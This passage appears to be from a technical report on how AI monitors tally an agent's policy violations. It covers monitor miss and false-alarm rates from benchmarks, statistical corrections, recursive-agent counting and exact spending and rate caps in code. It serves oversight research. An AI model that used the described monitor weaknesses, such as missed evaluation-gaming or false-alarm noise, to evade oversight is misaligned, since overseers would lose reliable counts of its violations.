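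In *Crypto Accounting Bench*, Khattab, Khattab and Ibrahem (2026) scored the steps of an accounting task separately, which shows where models go wrong in a way that a single score for the whole task doesn't. Their company, Entendre Finance, took 118 cryptocurrency transactions from seven organisations and asked 12 models, which could run commands on a computer, to reproduce the entry each organisation had recorded. In each model's best of three attempts, the amounts were right 97.8% of the time, but the most important account, which determines how the transaction is treated, was right only 56.3% of the time.

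The comparison overstates how well models handle numbers, because each entry had only about two lines and the models received the transaction values, so they had little to add up. It may also understate their judgement, because they had to choose from a median of 569 accounts and were marked wrong if they differed from the organisation's records, even when their choice was defensible. Still, the result is the reverse of that in *FinAuditing*, where most failures were calculation errors. An overseer that enforces a cap on entertainment spending must similarly decide whether each payment counts as entertainment, so it can get every amount right and still report the wrong total if it misclassifies a payment.

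## What happens to a tally when the overseer misjudges some of the items?

When violations are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make an overseer's tally several times too high, however well it adds.

Suppose an agent sent *N* replies to customers in a week, and *K* of them broke company policy. The overseer judges each reply separately, with miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f*, and a program counts the replies it flags. On average, the overseer catches *K*(1 − *m*) of the violations and wrongly flags (*N* − *K*)*f* of the permitted replies:

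expected tally = *K*(1 − *m*) + (*N* − *K*)*f*

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 replies in a week, and 20 of them are violations. An overseer that misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other replies will, on average, catch 18 violations and add about 50 false alarms, for a tally of about 68. If the company tolerates up to 20 violations a week, the agent has complied, but the tally is more than three times the limit. An overseer that caught every violation but had the same false alarm rate would do no better, since its tally would average about 70.

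The tally can also be too low. Misses and false alarms cancel out when the share of violations equals *f*/(*m* + *f*), as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study of language models that grade other models' answers. In the example, that share is about 4.8%, or 476 of the 10,000 replies. The average tally is too high when there are fewer violations than that and too low when there are more. A company with a limit of twenty is far below 476, so false alarms matter most. If one item in a thousand is a violation, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flagged items false alarms, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026).

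### Correcting the total

If the company knows *m* and *f*, it can solve the formula for *K*:

estimated *K* = (tally − *Nf*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) review it in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In the example, it gives (67.9 − 50)/0.895 = 20, the true number. It corrects only the total and can't show which of the 68 flagged replies were violations, so it can't help a gate that has to allow or block each one.

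The estimate is also right only on average, because the number of errors varies by chance. If the errors are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the estimate is

√[*Km*(1 − *m*) + (*N* − *K*)*f*(1 − *f*)] / (1 − *m* − *f*)

which is about 8 in the example. About 95% of the time, the estimate will be between 4 and 36.

That assumes the company knows *f* exactly. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%. If the company believes the rate is 0.4%, the estimate averages 31 instead of 20, and if it believes the rate is 0.6%, the estimate averages 9. An error of a tenth of a percentage point therefore shifts the estimate by about 11, more than half the true count.

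If *m* and *f* add up to one, the overseer flags violations and permitted items equally often, and the tally contains no information about *K*. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a case close to this. The automatic gate on a food-ordering agent failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so it missed essentially all defects of this kind. A language model that scored the agent's conversations often noted the defects, but nothing connected its notes to the gate. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that no correction can work when a gate flags nothing, but the main problem here was the gate's miss rate. If an overseer is known to miss only 10% of violations, a tally of zero is good evidence that there were few.

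### Errors that come in groups

Agents often send nearly identical replies, and an overseer that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. If an agent sends a permitted stock reply 200 times, an overseer that mistakes it for a prohibited one can overcount by 200.

When the errors on *n* similar items have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies this standard formula to human ratings. If the permitted replies in the example come in groups of 50 with a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 5.9. The standard deviation of the corrected estimate then rises from 8 to about 19, almost as large as the true count.

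Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found errors grouped in this way. Claude Haiku 4.5 read 180 short answers to science questions and decided whether each answer contained each of ten points on a checklist. It got 85 of the 1,800 decisions wrong, and 25 of those errors concerned five of the 130 points. Zhu puts the error rate between 2.6% and 6.9%, allowing for errors shared between answers to the same question. If the decisions had been independent, the range would have been about half as wide.

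Averaging more judgements removes little of this error. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of an item by the same model are worth only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. Using different models helps more, but they make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models did not meaningfully outperform its best member on any dataset.

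### Where the alarm has to sound

A company that wants to catch nearly every breach with a noisy count has to set its alarm below the limit. Suppose the limit is 50 violations, the corrected tally has a standard deviation of 4, and the company wants a 99% chance of catching an agent with 51 violations. A normally distributed tally falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average only 1% of the time. The threshold is therefore 51 − 2.33 × 4 ≈ 41.7, so the alarm has to sound at any tally above 41.

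An agent with 45 violations is within the limit but will set off this alarm about four times in five. An agent would have to stay at 32 violations or fewer to keep its risk of a false accusation below 1%.

If the company also wants to be 99% sure before it accuses an agent with exactly 50 violations, it needs a tally of at least 60. A tally from 42 to 59 is inconclusive, so a person would have to look at the replies.

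A standard deviation of 4 is not pessimistic. An overseer that misses 5% of violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of permitted replies reaches it with a log of only 2,400 replies, even if its errors are independent and the company knows both rates exactly.

### Realistic error rates

*AutoMonitor-Bench* measures how often 22 models miss misbehaviour and how often they raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues collected 1,505 responses that contain misbehaviour, such as insecure code or an attempt to game an evaluation, and paired each with a harmless response. Each model judged whether a response contained misbehaviour, giving only a verdict in one version of the test and also quoting its evidence in another. Lower miss rates tended to come with higher false-alarm rates, with a moderate correlation of −0.54.

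The table applies some of these rates, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Code's overseer, to the example of 10,000 replies with 20 violations. The last two columns are calculated on the assumption that errors are independent and the rates are known exactly.

| Overseer | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Average tally | Standard deviation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, verdict only | 15% | 36% | 3,610 | 98 |
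| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with evidence | 7% | 58% | 5,807 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3, verdict only | 17% | 41% | 4,108 | 117 |
| GPT-4o mini, verdict only | 36% | 32% | 3,206 | 146 |
| Claude Code, first check only | 6.6% | 8.5% | 867 | 33 |
| Claude Code, both checks | 17% | 0.4% | 57 | 8 |

An overseer with the benchmark's error rates could not reliably count twenty violations among 10,000 replies. But the benchmark's harmless responses are probably harder to judge than ordinary replies, because they answer the same requests as the harmful ones, and many of those requests contain misleading hints or incentives to cheat. Anthropic measured its overseer's false alarm rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which are closer to a company's normal traffic, although that overseer was looking for dangerous actions rather than rude replies.

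The best overseer for blocking single actions may be a poor one for counting. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many violations when it had to quote evidence, but it also raised more false alarms, which made the corrected count less precise. Claude Code's second check lets more dangerous actions through but raises fewer false alarms, so it would make a count of rare violations about four times as precise.

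The rates also depend on the kind of violation. With verdicts only, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1% of safety and permission violations but 33% of cases where a model had given in to a misleading hint or other bias. A company that corrects its tally with an average miss rate will get the wrong total whenever the mix of violations changes.

*AutoMonitor-Bench* doesn't test counting, and its results don't show whether a model that misjudges one item is likely to misjudge similar ones. Yang and colleagues also chose mostly inexpensive models, and newer ones may do better.

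### Measuring the error rates by hand

A company can estimate *m* and *f* by having people check a random sample of the items the overseer judged. The sample has to include unflagged items, because all the misses are among them.

The number of items people have to check depends on the precision the company needs. Lee and colleagues calculate that checking about 200 items can be enough for a 95% confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide, in an example where the model's two error rates are 10% and 30%. That precision is useful for estimating what share of answers are correct, but it is far too coarse for enforcing a limit of twenty violations among 10,000 replies, because ten percentage points is 1,000 replies.

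Both Lee and colleagues and Edwards and colleagues give formulas for the extra uncertainty. If people have checked *n*₁ violations and *n*₀ permitted items, the expression under the square root above gains two terms:

*K*²*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*₁ + (*N* − *K*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*n*₀

The last term dominates when violations are rare. The table shows its effect in the example, assuming the company has also checked 50 known violations.

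| Permitted replies checked | Standard deviation of the corrected total |
|---|---|
| 200 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 5,000 | 14 |
| 50,000 | 9 |

Checking 5,000 replies at one minute each would take about 83 hours. The company could reuse the measured rates for later weeks only if the rates stayed the same.

A random sample is even less informative about the miss rate, because 1,000 replies would contain only about two violations. The company would have to collect known violations from earlier incidents or write some itself, and invented ones may be easier to spot. Claude Code's overseer missed 17% of real overreaching actions but only 5.7% of Anthropic's synthetic attempts to leak data.

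Human checks can also replace the overseer's count. If people check 1,000 random replies and multiply the number of violations they find by ten, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 13, half of what the company gets by using the same checks to correct the overseer's tally. Lee and colleagues derive a general condition for when correcting a model's judgements is the better use of human time. When violations are rare, the condition is roughly that the false alarm rate is well below the share of violations. In the example, the false alarm rate is more than twice that share. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on which of two model answers is better, met the condition.

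Checking only the replies the overseer flagged takes much less work here. People read about 68 replies, discard the false alarms and find about 18 violations. Dividing 18 by 0.9 to allow for misses gives an estimate of 20, with a standard deviation of only 1.5. The company no longer needs to know *f*, but it still needs to know *m*. If the overseer actually missed half of the violations, people would find about ten and the company would estimate eleven.

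Researchers already use the Rogan–Gladen correction on model judgements, sometimes with very few checked items. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided which of 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The researchers based their correction on 164 human-labelled pairs, and the false alarm rate of 3.2% came from three errors in 94 pairs. When GPT-5.4 called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the formula gave a negative number and they set the result to zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the rates for a film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected results were negative.

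The people who check the sample make mistakes too. When Zhang, Wang and Lei had two people independently label the same 80 conversations, one found 15 defective conversations and the other found nine. In seven of the eight conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a real defect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that such misses are more likely when violations are rare, because people who seldom see a positive case tend to answer "no" more often. Long sessions may also reduce accuracy. In a study by Anthropic, testers approving an agent's commands stopped about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They didn't know they were supposed to look for danger, so trained checkers should do better.

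### When the measured rates stop applying

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works if violations become more or less common, as long as *m* and *f* stay the same. Lee and colleagues consider this assumption plausible when the same model judges every item with the same instructions, but Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that it can fail when the items come from a different source.

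Fiedler had models grade answers to exam questions and compared how well they judged answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The score was 1 − *m* − *f*, the denominator of the correction, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is correct. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Using one set of error rates for both Qwen and Gemma could make the more accurate model appear, with high confidence, to be the less accurate one. A low score also magnifies any mistake in the rates. Dividing by 0.09 makes an error in the false alarm count about eleven times larger, while dividing by 0.895, as in the example above, makes it 12% larger.

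An alternative, prediction-powered inference, avoids this division. People check a random sample from the log, and the company adjusts the tally by the average difference between their judgements and the overseer's, scaled up to the whole log. In the example, a sample of 1,000 replies would contain about 6.8 flagged replies and two violations, an overcount of 4.8. The overcount for all 10,000 replies would therefore be 48, and subtracting that from 68 gives 20. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version of this method gave reliable confidence intervals even when the judge was poor. But each log needs a fresh sample. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if violations are more or less common in the sample than in the log.

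Retraining the overseer can also change its error rates. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to recognise insecure code, the share of insecure code it missed fell from 59% to zero, but the share it missed of code that games an evaluation rose from 49% to 86%. A company would therefore have to measure the rates again after each retraining, and Fiedler recommends measuring them separately for each model whose output is being judged. These measurements take up much of the labour that an automatic count was supposed to save.

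## Does giving the overseer code and tools close the gap?

Code can close the gap for recorded quantities, but it only narrows it for quantities that depend on judgment, because a model still has to judge every item and its mistakes go into the total. The evidence again comes from tests of models in general.

### Three ways to combine a model with code

*No More Free Lunch* (2026) reproduces an *Oolong* question that involves both kinds of quantity. The text lists 59 general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. The model has to say which of six labels, such as "location" or "human being", is most common among the questions from April. A program can use the dates to pick out the April questions, but the labels are not in the text, so a person or a model has to decide which label fits each question.

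The simplest design leaves everything to a program. A coding agent (a model that can run commands and write scripts) gets a file instead of the text. It prints a few lines to see the format, then writes a script that splits each line into fields and counts the lines that match. To label the lines, the script has to rely on text patterns. *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the user with the most contradictory sentence pairs among 1,772 pairs. Its script searched for words such as "not" and "never". The agent then checked some of the results and added patterns such as "only one".

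In a recursive language model, a program calls a model wherever the task needs judgement. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the text in a Python environment and give the main model only the text's length and opening. The main model writes code that cuts the text into pieces, sends each piece to a model with a question, and combines the answers.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) includes a complete run. The main model had to say whether "location" was more or less common than "human being" among 787 questions. It looked at the format, extracted the questions and sent them to a model in 40 batches of up to 20. Its code then counted 108 locations and 143 human beings, and the main model correctly answered that locations were less common. On a text with 6,374 questions, the same approach took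 319 batches.

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes the most elaborate design, a recursive agent harness, in which agents can start further agents. The main agent writes a script that starts many agents at once, one for each item or group of items. Each has its own context window and can read files, run code and search the web, so it can check a text pattern against its own reading of an entry, which a single call to a model without tools can't do. The agents save their answers to a shared file, and the script combines them.

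### Recorded quantities

When nothing needs judging, a program that the model writes itself can be completely accurate. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Qwen 3.6 35B and Gemma 4 31B, on 1,200 tasks built from *Oolong* texts, with the correct labels supplied. A typical task was to choose "handle immediately" if more than 100 users had reported an error and "continue monitoring" otherwise. Each model wrote a Python program for each task, and both got all 1,200 right.

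Without tools, the same models did far worse. On 174 tasks of this kind, Qwen's best score was 31% and Gemma's was 43%. Those scores include 80 tasks marked wrong because their texts were too long for the models. On the other 94, Qwen's best score was 57% and Gemma's was 80%.

The models received tidy records and an exact description of the calculation. An overseer has to get the records from a log and work out the calculation from a written rule, so the 100% result covers only counting and comparing.

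The program should also do the comparison, because an overseer given a correct total can still reach the wrong verdict. In another test, software supplied the exact total and the model only had to apply the decision rule. Gemma was right on all 3,969 tasks, but Qwen was right on only 93%.

### Counting different items with a sketch

Some limits apply to distinct items, such as how many different people an agent may email. A counter that adds one for every email would count some people twice, so the checker has to recognise people it has already counted. Song and colleagues handle this with a HyperLogLog sketch, a compact summary that estimates how many different items have appeared. Software updates the sketch while the model reads, and the model receives the estimate without writing a program.

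A hash function turns each identity into 64 bits that look random but are always the same for that identity. Eleven of the bits select one of *m* = 2,048 registers, each holding a small number. The software counts the zeros at the start of the remaining bits, adds one, and stores the result in the register if it is higher than the number already there. A repeated identity gives the same result in the same register, so it changes nothing.

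High results are rare, since a result of *r* has a probability of 1/2^*r*. If many registers hold high numbers, many different identities must have appeared. The estimate is

*n* ≈ α*m*² / Σⱼ 2^(−*M*ⱼ)

where *M*ⱼ is the number in register *j* and α is about 0.72. For small counts, the software instead uses *m* ln(*m*/*V*), where *V* is the number of registers still at zero. The sketch takes up two kilobytes however long the log is. Software can also combine sketches from separate parts of a log by keeping the higher number in each register, which gives exactly the same sketch as one pass through the whole log.

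Gemma made the right decision on 99.2% of the 3,969 tasks with the sketch and 100% with the exact total. Qwen got 89% with the sketch and 93% with the exact total.

The standard error of the estimate is about 1.04/√*m* for *m* registers, or 2.3% for 2,048 registers. That is too imprecise to enforce a strict limit. If an agent may contact at most 10,000 different accounts, the standard error at that limit is 230 accounts. For a 99% chance of catching an agent that contacted 10,001, the alarm would have to sound when the estimate reached about 9,465.

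A larger sketch is a poor remedy, because reducing the standard error to one account would take about 108 million registers, or 108 megabytes. An exact list of 10,000 identities would take up only about 150 kilobytes, at the roughly 15 bytes per identity in the researchers' data. Below about 139 identities, the list is even smaller than the two-kilobyte sketch. A company that enforces a strict limit should keep the list, and use a sketch only when a log is enormous and a rough figure is good enough. A spending cap requires only a running sum, which is exact.

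### Judged quantities: the comparison on 199 questions

Lumer and colleagues tested recursive agents on 199 questions from the synthetic half of *Oolong*, where the model has to work out the labels. The texts ranged from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. The researchers compared their results with scores that Cao and colleagues had measured.

| System | Main model | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
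| Model reads the text | GPT-5 | 59.2% | Cao and colleagues |
| Recursive language model | GPT-5 | 64.4% | Cao and colleagues |
| Coding agent (OpenAI's Codex) | GPT-5 | 71.8% | Cao and colleagues |
| Recursive agents | GPT-5 | 81.4% | Lumer and colleagues |
| Recursive agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | Lumer and colleagues |

The order is plausible, but the sizes of the gaps are less certain than they look in the table. GPT-5 could not read the longest texts in one go, so Cao and colleagues split anything over 200,000 tokens into 200,000-token windows that overlapped by 50,000 tokens, and had GPT-5 combine the answers. In a very long text, about a third of the entries appear in two windows, so adding the windows' counts would give a total about a third too high.

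The gap between recursive language models and recursive agents may be partly due to which models did the labelling. Cao and colleagues used the original setup for recursive language models, in which the smaller GPT-5-mini answers the questions about each piece. Every recursive agent in the fourth row ran on GPT-5.

The two teams may not have used the same questions either. Cao and colleagues describe a sample of 200 questions on texts averaging 536,000 tokens, while the texts in the later test averaged 629,000. Lumer and colleagues report a gain of 9.6 points over the coding agent (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 14.8), but they treat the coding agent's score as exact. If the two scores are independent and equally uncertain, the interval widens to roughly 2 to 17 points.

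Very long inputs can still lower accuracy. With GPT-5, recursive agents scored at least 86% at every length up to 64,000 tokens, but only 53% at one million and 67% at four million. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they scored at least 76% at every length. Each length had only 14 to 16 questions, so the individual scores are rough.

Less orderly text is also harder. On transcripts of the Dungeons & Dragons show, the coding agent scored 33.7%, against 22.5% for GPT-5 reading the text. These transcripts resemble a week of customer conversations more closely than a list of labelled questions does, but Lumer and colleagues did not test recursive agents on them.

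### Why numerical answers remain weak

Counting was the weakest part of the recursive agents' performance. With GPT-5, they scored 69.3% on the 59 questions with a numerical answer, but between 86% and 90% on questions about users, labels and comparisons. (They scored 60% on dates, but there were only five of those questions.)

*Oolong*'s rule that a near miss earns only partial credit can't explain the low score, although Lumer and colleagues attribute the score to it. Wrong answers to the other questions get no credit at all, and scoring the numbers the same way would have lowered the result. The agents' average score works out to about 40.9 points on the 59 counting questions, so at most 40 answers were exactly right and at least 19 were wrong.

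Mislabelled items are a better explanation. A model can mislabel dozens of items and still correctly identify the most common label if that label has a large lead. But a single error makes a count wrong unless another error cancels it out.

One *Oolong* text contains 3,182 questions, of which 521 have the label "entity". Suppose a model misses 2% of those 521 and wrongly applies the label to 0.4% of the others. It judges about 99.3% of the questions correctly, and its two kinds of error cancel out on average. If the errors are independent and a program counts the labels, the total will be exactly right only about 9% of the time. The average score with partial credit will be about 0.45.

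So labelling errors well below 1% would be enough to cause poor scores on long texts. Lumer and colleagues don't report how accurate the individual labels were, and agents may also have lowered the scores by skipping entries. Perfect addition doesn't make the tally reliable in either case, and a company would still need to measure the overseer's error rates before correcting the total.

### Does deeper recursion help?

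A recursive language model of depth 0 can write code but can't call other models. At depth 1, it can also call other models, but these can only answer. At depth 2, the models it calls can also write code and call further models. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab compared these settings on 50 *Oolong* questions about texts of 131,000 tokens, using GPT-5 and the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder.

| Setting | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
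|---|---|---|
| Model reads the text | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| Depth 0 | 36.0 | 43.5 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | 48.0 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | 26.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 32.0 |

For GPT-5, code helped only when the code could call a model. Without such calls, models relied on keywords. Allowing more than one level of calls changed GPT-5's score by only two points, which is a single question, but made Qwen3-Coder much worse. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors when writing code, and at greater depth the models it called also had to write code, so they could make the same errors.

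Deeper recursion did help GPT-5 on a harder task, listing all pairs of users who met certain conditions. Its score rose from 58 at depth 1 to 76 at depth 3. An overseer that counts violations can label replies one by one without comparing pairs, so it has little reason to go beyond depth 1.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the experiment with two other open-weight models on 20 shorter *Oolong* texts. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0% when it read the text, 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. Kimi K2's score fell from 86.6% when it read the text to 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2.

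DeepSeek's apparent improvement is misleading. Wang found that, without code, the model had worked out the answers but written long explanations instead of using the required format. The drop from depth 1 to depth 2 is also less than two questions' worth for either model, and each test ran only once. Kimi's loss of more than 26 points at depth 1 is stronger evidence, and it shows that a model that already does well on texts of this length can do worse when it has to work through code. In one run, Kimi computed a count of five and then returned the line of Python that would have printed it.

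### When the overseer misuses the tool or ignores it

A tool helps only if the overseer uses it for the right step. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab give an example of a coding agent that used code where the task required judgement. The agent had to say whether questions with the label "numeric value" were more common than those with the label "description and abstract concept". It told a second agent to use shell commands to count the lines with each label, but the lines had no labels. The commands returned counts of 12 and 1.

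The text contained 787 questions, and the agent's answer, "more common", was correct by chance. On a text with 6,374 questions, the agent repeated the same steps, got 12 and 1 again, and gave the same answer, which was wrong this time. The agent would have received full marks if it had been tested only on the shorter text. An overseer that searches a log for the word "violation" could likewise return a precise number that is unrelated to the actual number of violations.

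Sometimes a model has no real alternative to text matching. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, an agent limited to 32,000 tokens of context had to answer questions about transcripts of at least 55,000 tokens. Without other agents to share the reading, it could only search for patterns or print selected passages.

In other cases, the model could delegate the judging but doesn't. Across eight benchmarks, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab found that two models without special training called another model in only 43% and 50% of runs, though some of the tasks may not have needed it. Training the stronger model on worked examples raised its rate to 97%, and its score on the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts rose from 33.3 to 43.2. But another form of training left the rate at 45% and raised the transcript score further, to 49.5, so making more calls is not enough to get the best score.

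Lumer and colleagues also list cases, mostly on longer texts, in which the main agent answered directly without starting other agents. They don't say how many there were, and elsewhere they write that every run produced a script to start agents. They had told the main agent to answer simple questions directly. An overseer with the same instruction might treat a question about a long log as simple and answer it directly.

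### Letting fixed software run the loop

A company can remove some of these failures by running the loop in fixed software instead of letting the model write it. In Ehrlich and Blackman's system, the model makes a single request that names a file of items, a question to ask about each one and the format of the answer. The software then sends each item to a model separately, 16 at a time. It checks the format of every answer, retries those that don't fit and marks any item that keeps failing. A second version starts a full agent for each item.

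The coding agent Volt scored 74.8 on one *Oolong* collection, compared with 70.3 for Claude Code. Both used Claude Opus 4.6, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 available for labelling. Claude Code was slightly better on texts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, and Volt was better on all longer ones. These scores exclude answers that the model appeared to have memorised, and including them would shrink Volt's lead from 4.5 points to 2.3. Volt also manages its memory differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its fixed loop.

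It matters more to an overseer that no item disappears unnoticed. A model that writes its own loop can easily lose items. In one run that Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab print, an agent asked another to label 787 questions, got 103 labels back and carried on. Even the successful run on 787 questions used code that would print an error message and continue if it couldn't read a batch of labels, which would have left up to 20 questions out of the count.

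Software that records failures limits how large this kind of error can be. If three of 10,000 replies have no judgement, the overseer's tally can be at most three too low for that reason, and a person can read those three. The software can't detect a wrong judgement from the model if it is in the correct format.

The model in this system still prepares the list of items, writes the question and decides whether to use the tool. A company that checks the same rule every day can settle all three in advance, so the model only has to judge each reply.

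### Cost and delay

On the synthetic *Oolong* texts, Cao and colleagues report an average cost per question of $1.42 for GPT-5 reading the text, $0.92 for a recursive language model and $0.19 for the coding agent. The coding agent costs less because its scripts process text that no model reads, which also makes it unsuitable for quantities that require judgment. If a model has to judge every reply, most of the saving disappears.

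Lumer and colleagues did not measure how much compute recursive agents use. The number of agents grows with the number of items unless each agent handles a group of items, and every agent may have to reread shared text.

Costs can also vary widely between runs. In the original tests of recursive language models, a GPT-5 run at depth 1 cost $0.43 on average, with a standard deviation of $0.85. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab had to instruct Qwen3-Coder not to make too many calls, because it would otherwise make thousands for basic tasks.

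Delay matters most for a gate. On a simple search task, Wang found that DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds when it read the text, 89 seconds at depth 1 and 345 seconds at depth 2. The Kimi run that ended in a line of Python took 20 minutes. Making calls in parallel would shorten these times, but a gate that recounted the whole log before every payment would still be slow. Instead, a model could judge each action once, when it arrives, and software could store the result and update the tally.

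## Which limits can ordinary code enforce without a model?

Ordinary code can enforce an exact cap on a recorded quantity if it checks every action before the action takes effect and has the amount the action will add to the total. The arithmetic takes one line of code. In practice, caps fail because the check runs at the wrong time, nobody knows the amount in advance, or the software doesn't keep a total.

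### One counter for each key

A gate that enforces a daily cap per recipient keeps a separate counter for each combination of recipient and day. Programmers call such a combination a key. When the agent requests a payment *v* to recipient *k* on day *w*, the gate allows it only if

spent(*k*, *w*) + *v* ≤ cap

and then adds *v* to the counter. A refused payment leaves the counter unchanged. Suppose the cap is $500 and the agent has paid $300 to supplier A and $250 to supplier B. Another $250 to A would bring A's counter to $550, so the gate refuses it. The same payment to B brings B's counter to exactly $500 and goes through.

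A cap on the day's total needs its own counter, keyed only by day. If the company also limits the agent to $700 a day overall, the second payment to B fails after all, because it would bring the day's total to $800.

In *APEX*, Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues (2026) built a payment system that limits agents to $10 per request and $100 per day. Total spending in their tests was $550 without these limits and $400 with them. The size of that reduction depends on how many excessive requests the researchers sent, so it shows little more than that the check worked. If an agent retries a payment with the same identifier, the system returns the earlier result and doesn't pay or count it again.

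A counter is only as reliable as the amounts it receives. *TrustBound* (2026) describes a payment service that reads the amount from the signed checkout. If a $200 checkout arrives with separate data listing the price as $1, the service rejects it.

The choice of keys also determines which rules a company can add later. According to *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale*, PayPal's gateway keeps one counter for each combination of user, AI model and period, and adds counters together when a rule covers several models. If an administrator introduces a monthly cap on expensive models on 20 March, the gateway can count what each employee has already spent on them since 1 March. It could not do this with a single counter per user, which would not separate spending by model.

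### Calls per minute

The simplest way to enforce a limit of 100 calls per minute is a fixed window. The gate counts calls and resets the counter at the start of each clock minute. An agent can make 100 calls in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next, so 200 calls pass within two seconds.

A sliding window covers the sixty seconds before each new call. The gate stores the timestamps of the last 100 calls it allowed, and allows another only if the oldest is at least sixty seconds old. This enforces the limit exactly, but the gate has to store 100 timestamps for every key.

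A common shortcut estimates the sliding count from two fixed windows. Fifteen seconds into a minute, the gate adds three quarters of the previous minute's count to the current one. This assumes the earlier calls were evenly spread. If the limit is 100 calls a minute and all 100 came in the last second of the previous minute, the estimate falls while those calls are still within the last sixty seconds, and up to 199 calls can pass in a sixty-second period. They can't all pass at once, as they could with a fixed window.

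A token bucket works differently. (These tokens are permits and have nothing to do with the tokens of a language model.) The bucket holds at most *b* permits and refills at a rate of *r* per second, and each call uses up one. The gate stores only the current level and the time of the last update. When a call arrives Δ*t* seconds later, it computes

level = min(*b*, level + *r*Δ*t*)

and allows the call if the level is at least one. In any period of length *t*, the bucket starts with at most *b* permits and gains at most *rt*, so at most *b* + *rt* calls can pass.

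A bucket of 100 that refills at 100 per minute therefore lets through up to 200 calls in a minute. To guarantee no more than 100, the company has to choose *b* and *r* so that *b* + 60*r* ≤ 100, for example a bucket of 40 that refills at one call per second. An agent that works steadily then gets only 60 calls a minute.

| Method | What the gate stores for each key | Most calls in any 60 seconds |
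|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 100 | One count | 200 |
| Estimate from two windows | Two counts | 199 |
| Sliding window of 100 | 100 times | 100 |
| Bucket of 100, refilled at 100 per minute | A level and a time | 200 |
| Bucket of 40, refilled at 60 per minute | A level and a time | 100 |

An occasional burst of 200 may be harmless if the limit is there to protect a server from overload. But if a contract sets the limit as a maximum for any sixty seconds, the company needs a sliding window or a smaller bucket. Spending caps have the same problem, since a cap of $500 per calendar day allows $1,000 of spending within a few minutes around midnight.

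### Two requests at the same moment

Two requests that arrive together can both pass if the gate checks them against the same total before updating it. With a cap of $100 and $60 already spent, two simultaneous requests for $30 can take the total to $120. A lock prevents this by making one request wait until the gate has checked the other and updated the counter. The gate then refuses the waiting request because it would raise the total from $90 to $120.

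*Token Budgets* tested a spending limit with three agents that shared a budget of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent). Each agent made one model call that cost 23 units. Without a lock, all three calls went through in each of 30 runs and together cost 69 units per run. With a lock and a reservation for each call, the agents never exceeded the budget. The runs were nearly identical by design, so they show that overspending can happen but not how often it would happen elsewhere.

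Dividing the budget among agents in advance also works, and needs no shared counter. But when three agents got 20 units each, none could start, because the software had to set aside 31 units per call. With a total budget of 100, each agent got 33 units and all three finished. One agent can't spend another's share, so a company that divides its budget may refuse purchases it could afford.

Deployed payment systems can also have this error. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports a service that checked a customer's balance without reserving the money. It served 50 simultaneous requests but could collect payment for only four.

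### Reserving first and settling afterwards

A purchase can take seconds or hours, and a gate that held its lock for that long would stop all other spending. Instead, it can hold the lock just long enough to reserve the most that the purchase could cost, and record the actual cost later. It allows a request only if

spent + reserved + maximum cost ≤ cap

| Event, with a cap of $100 | Spent | Reserved | Available |
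|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Agent A requests up to $30; the gate reserves it | $60 | $30 | $10 |
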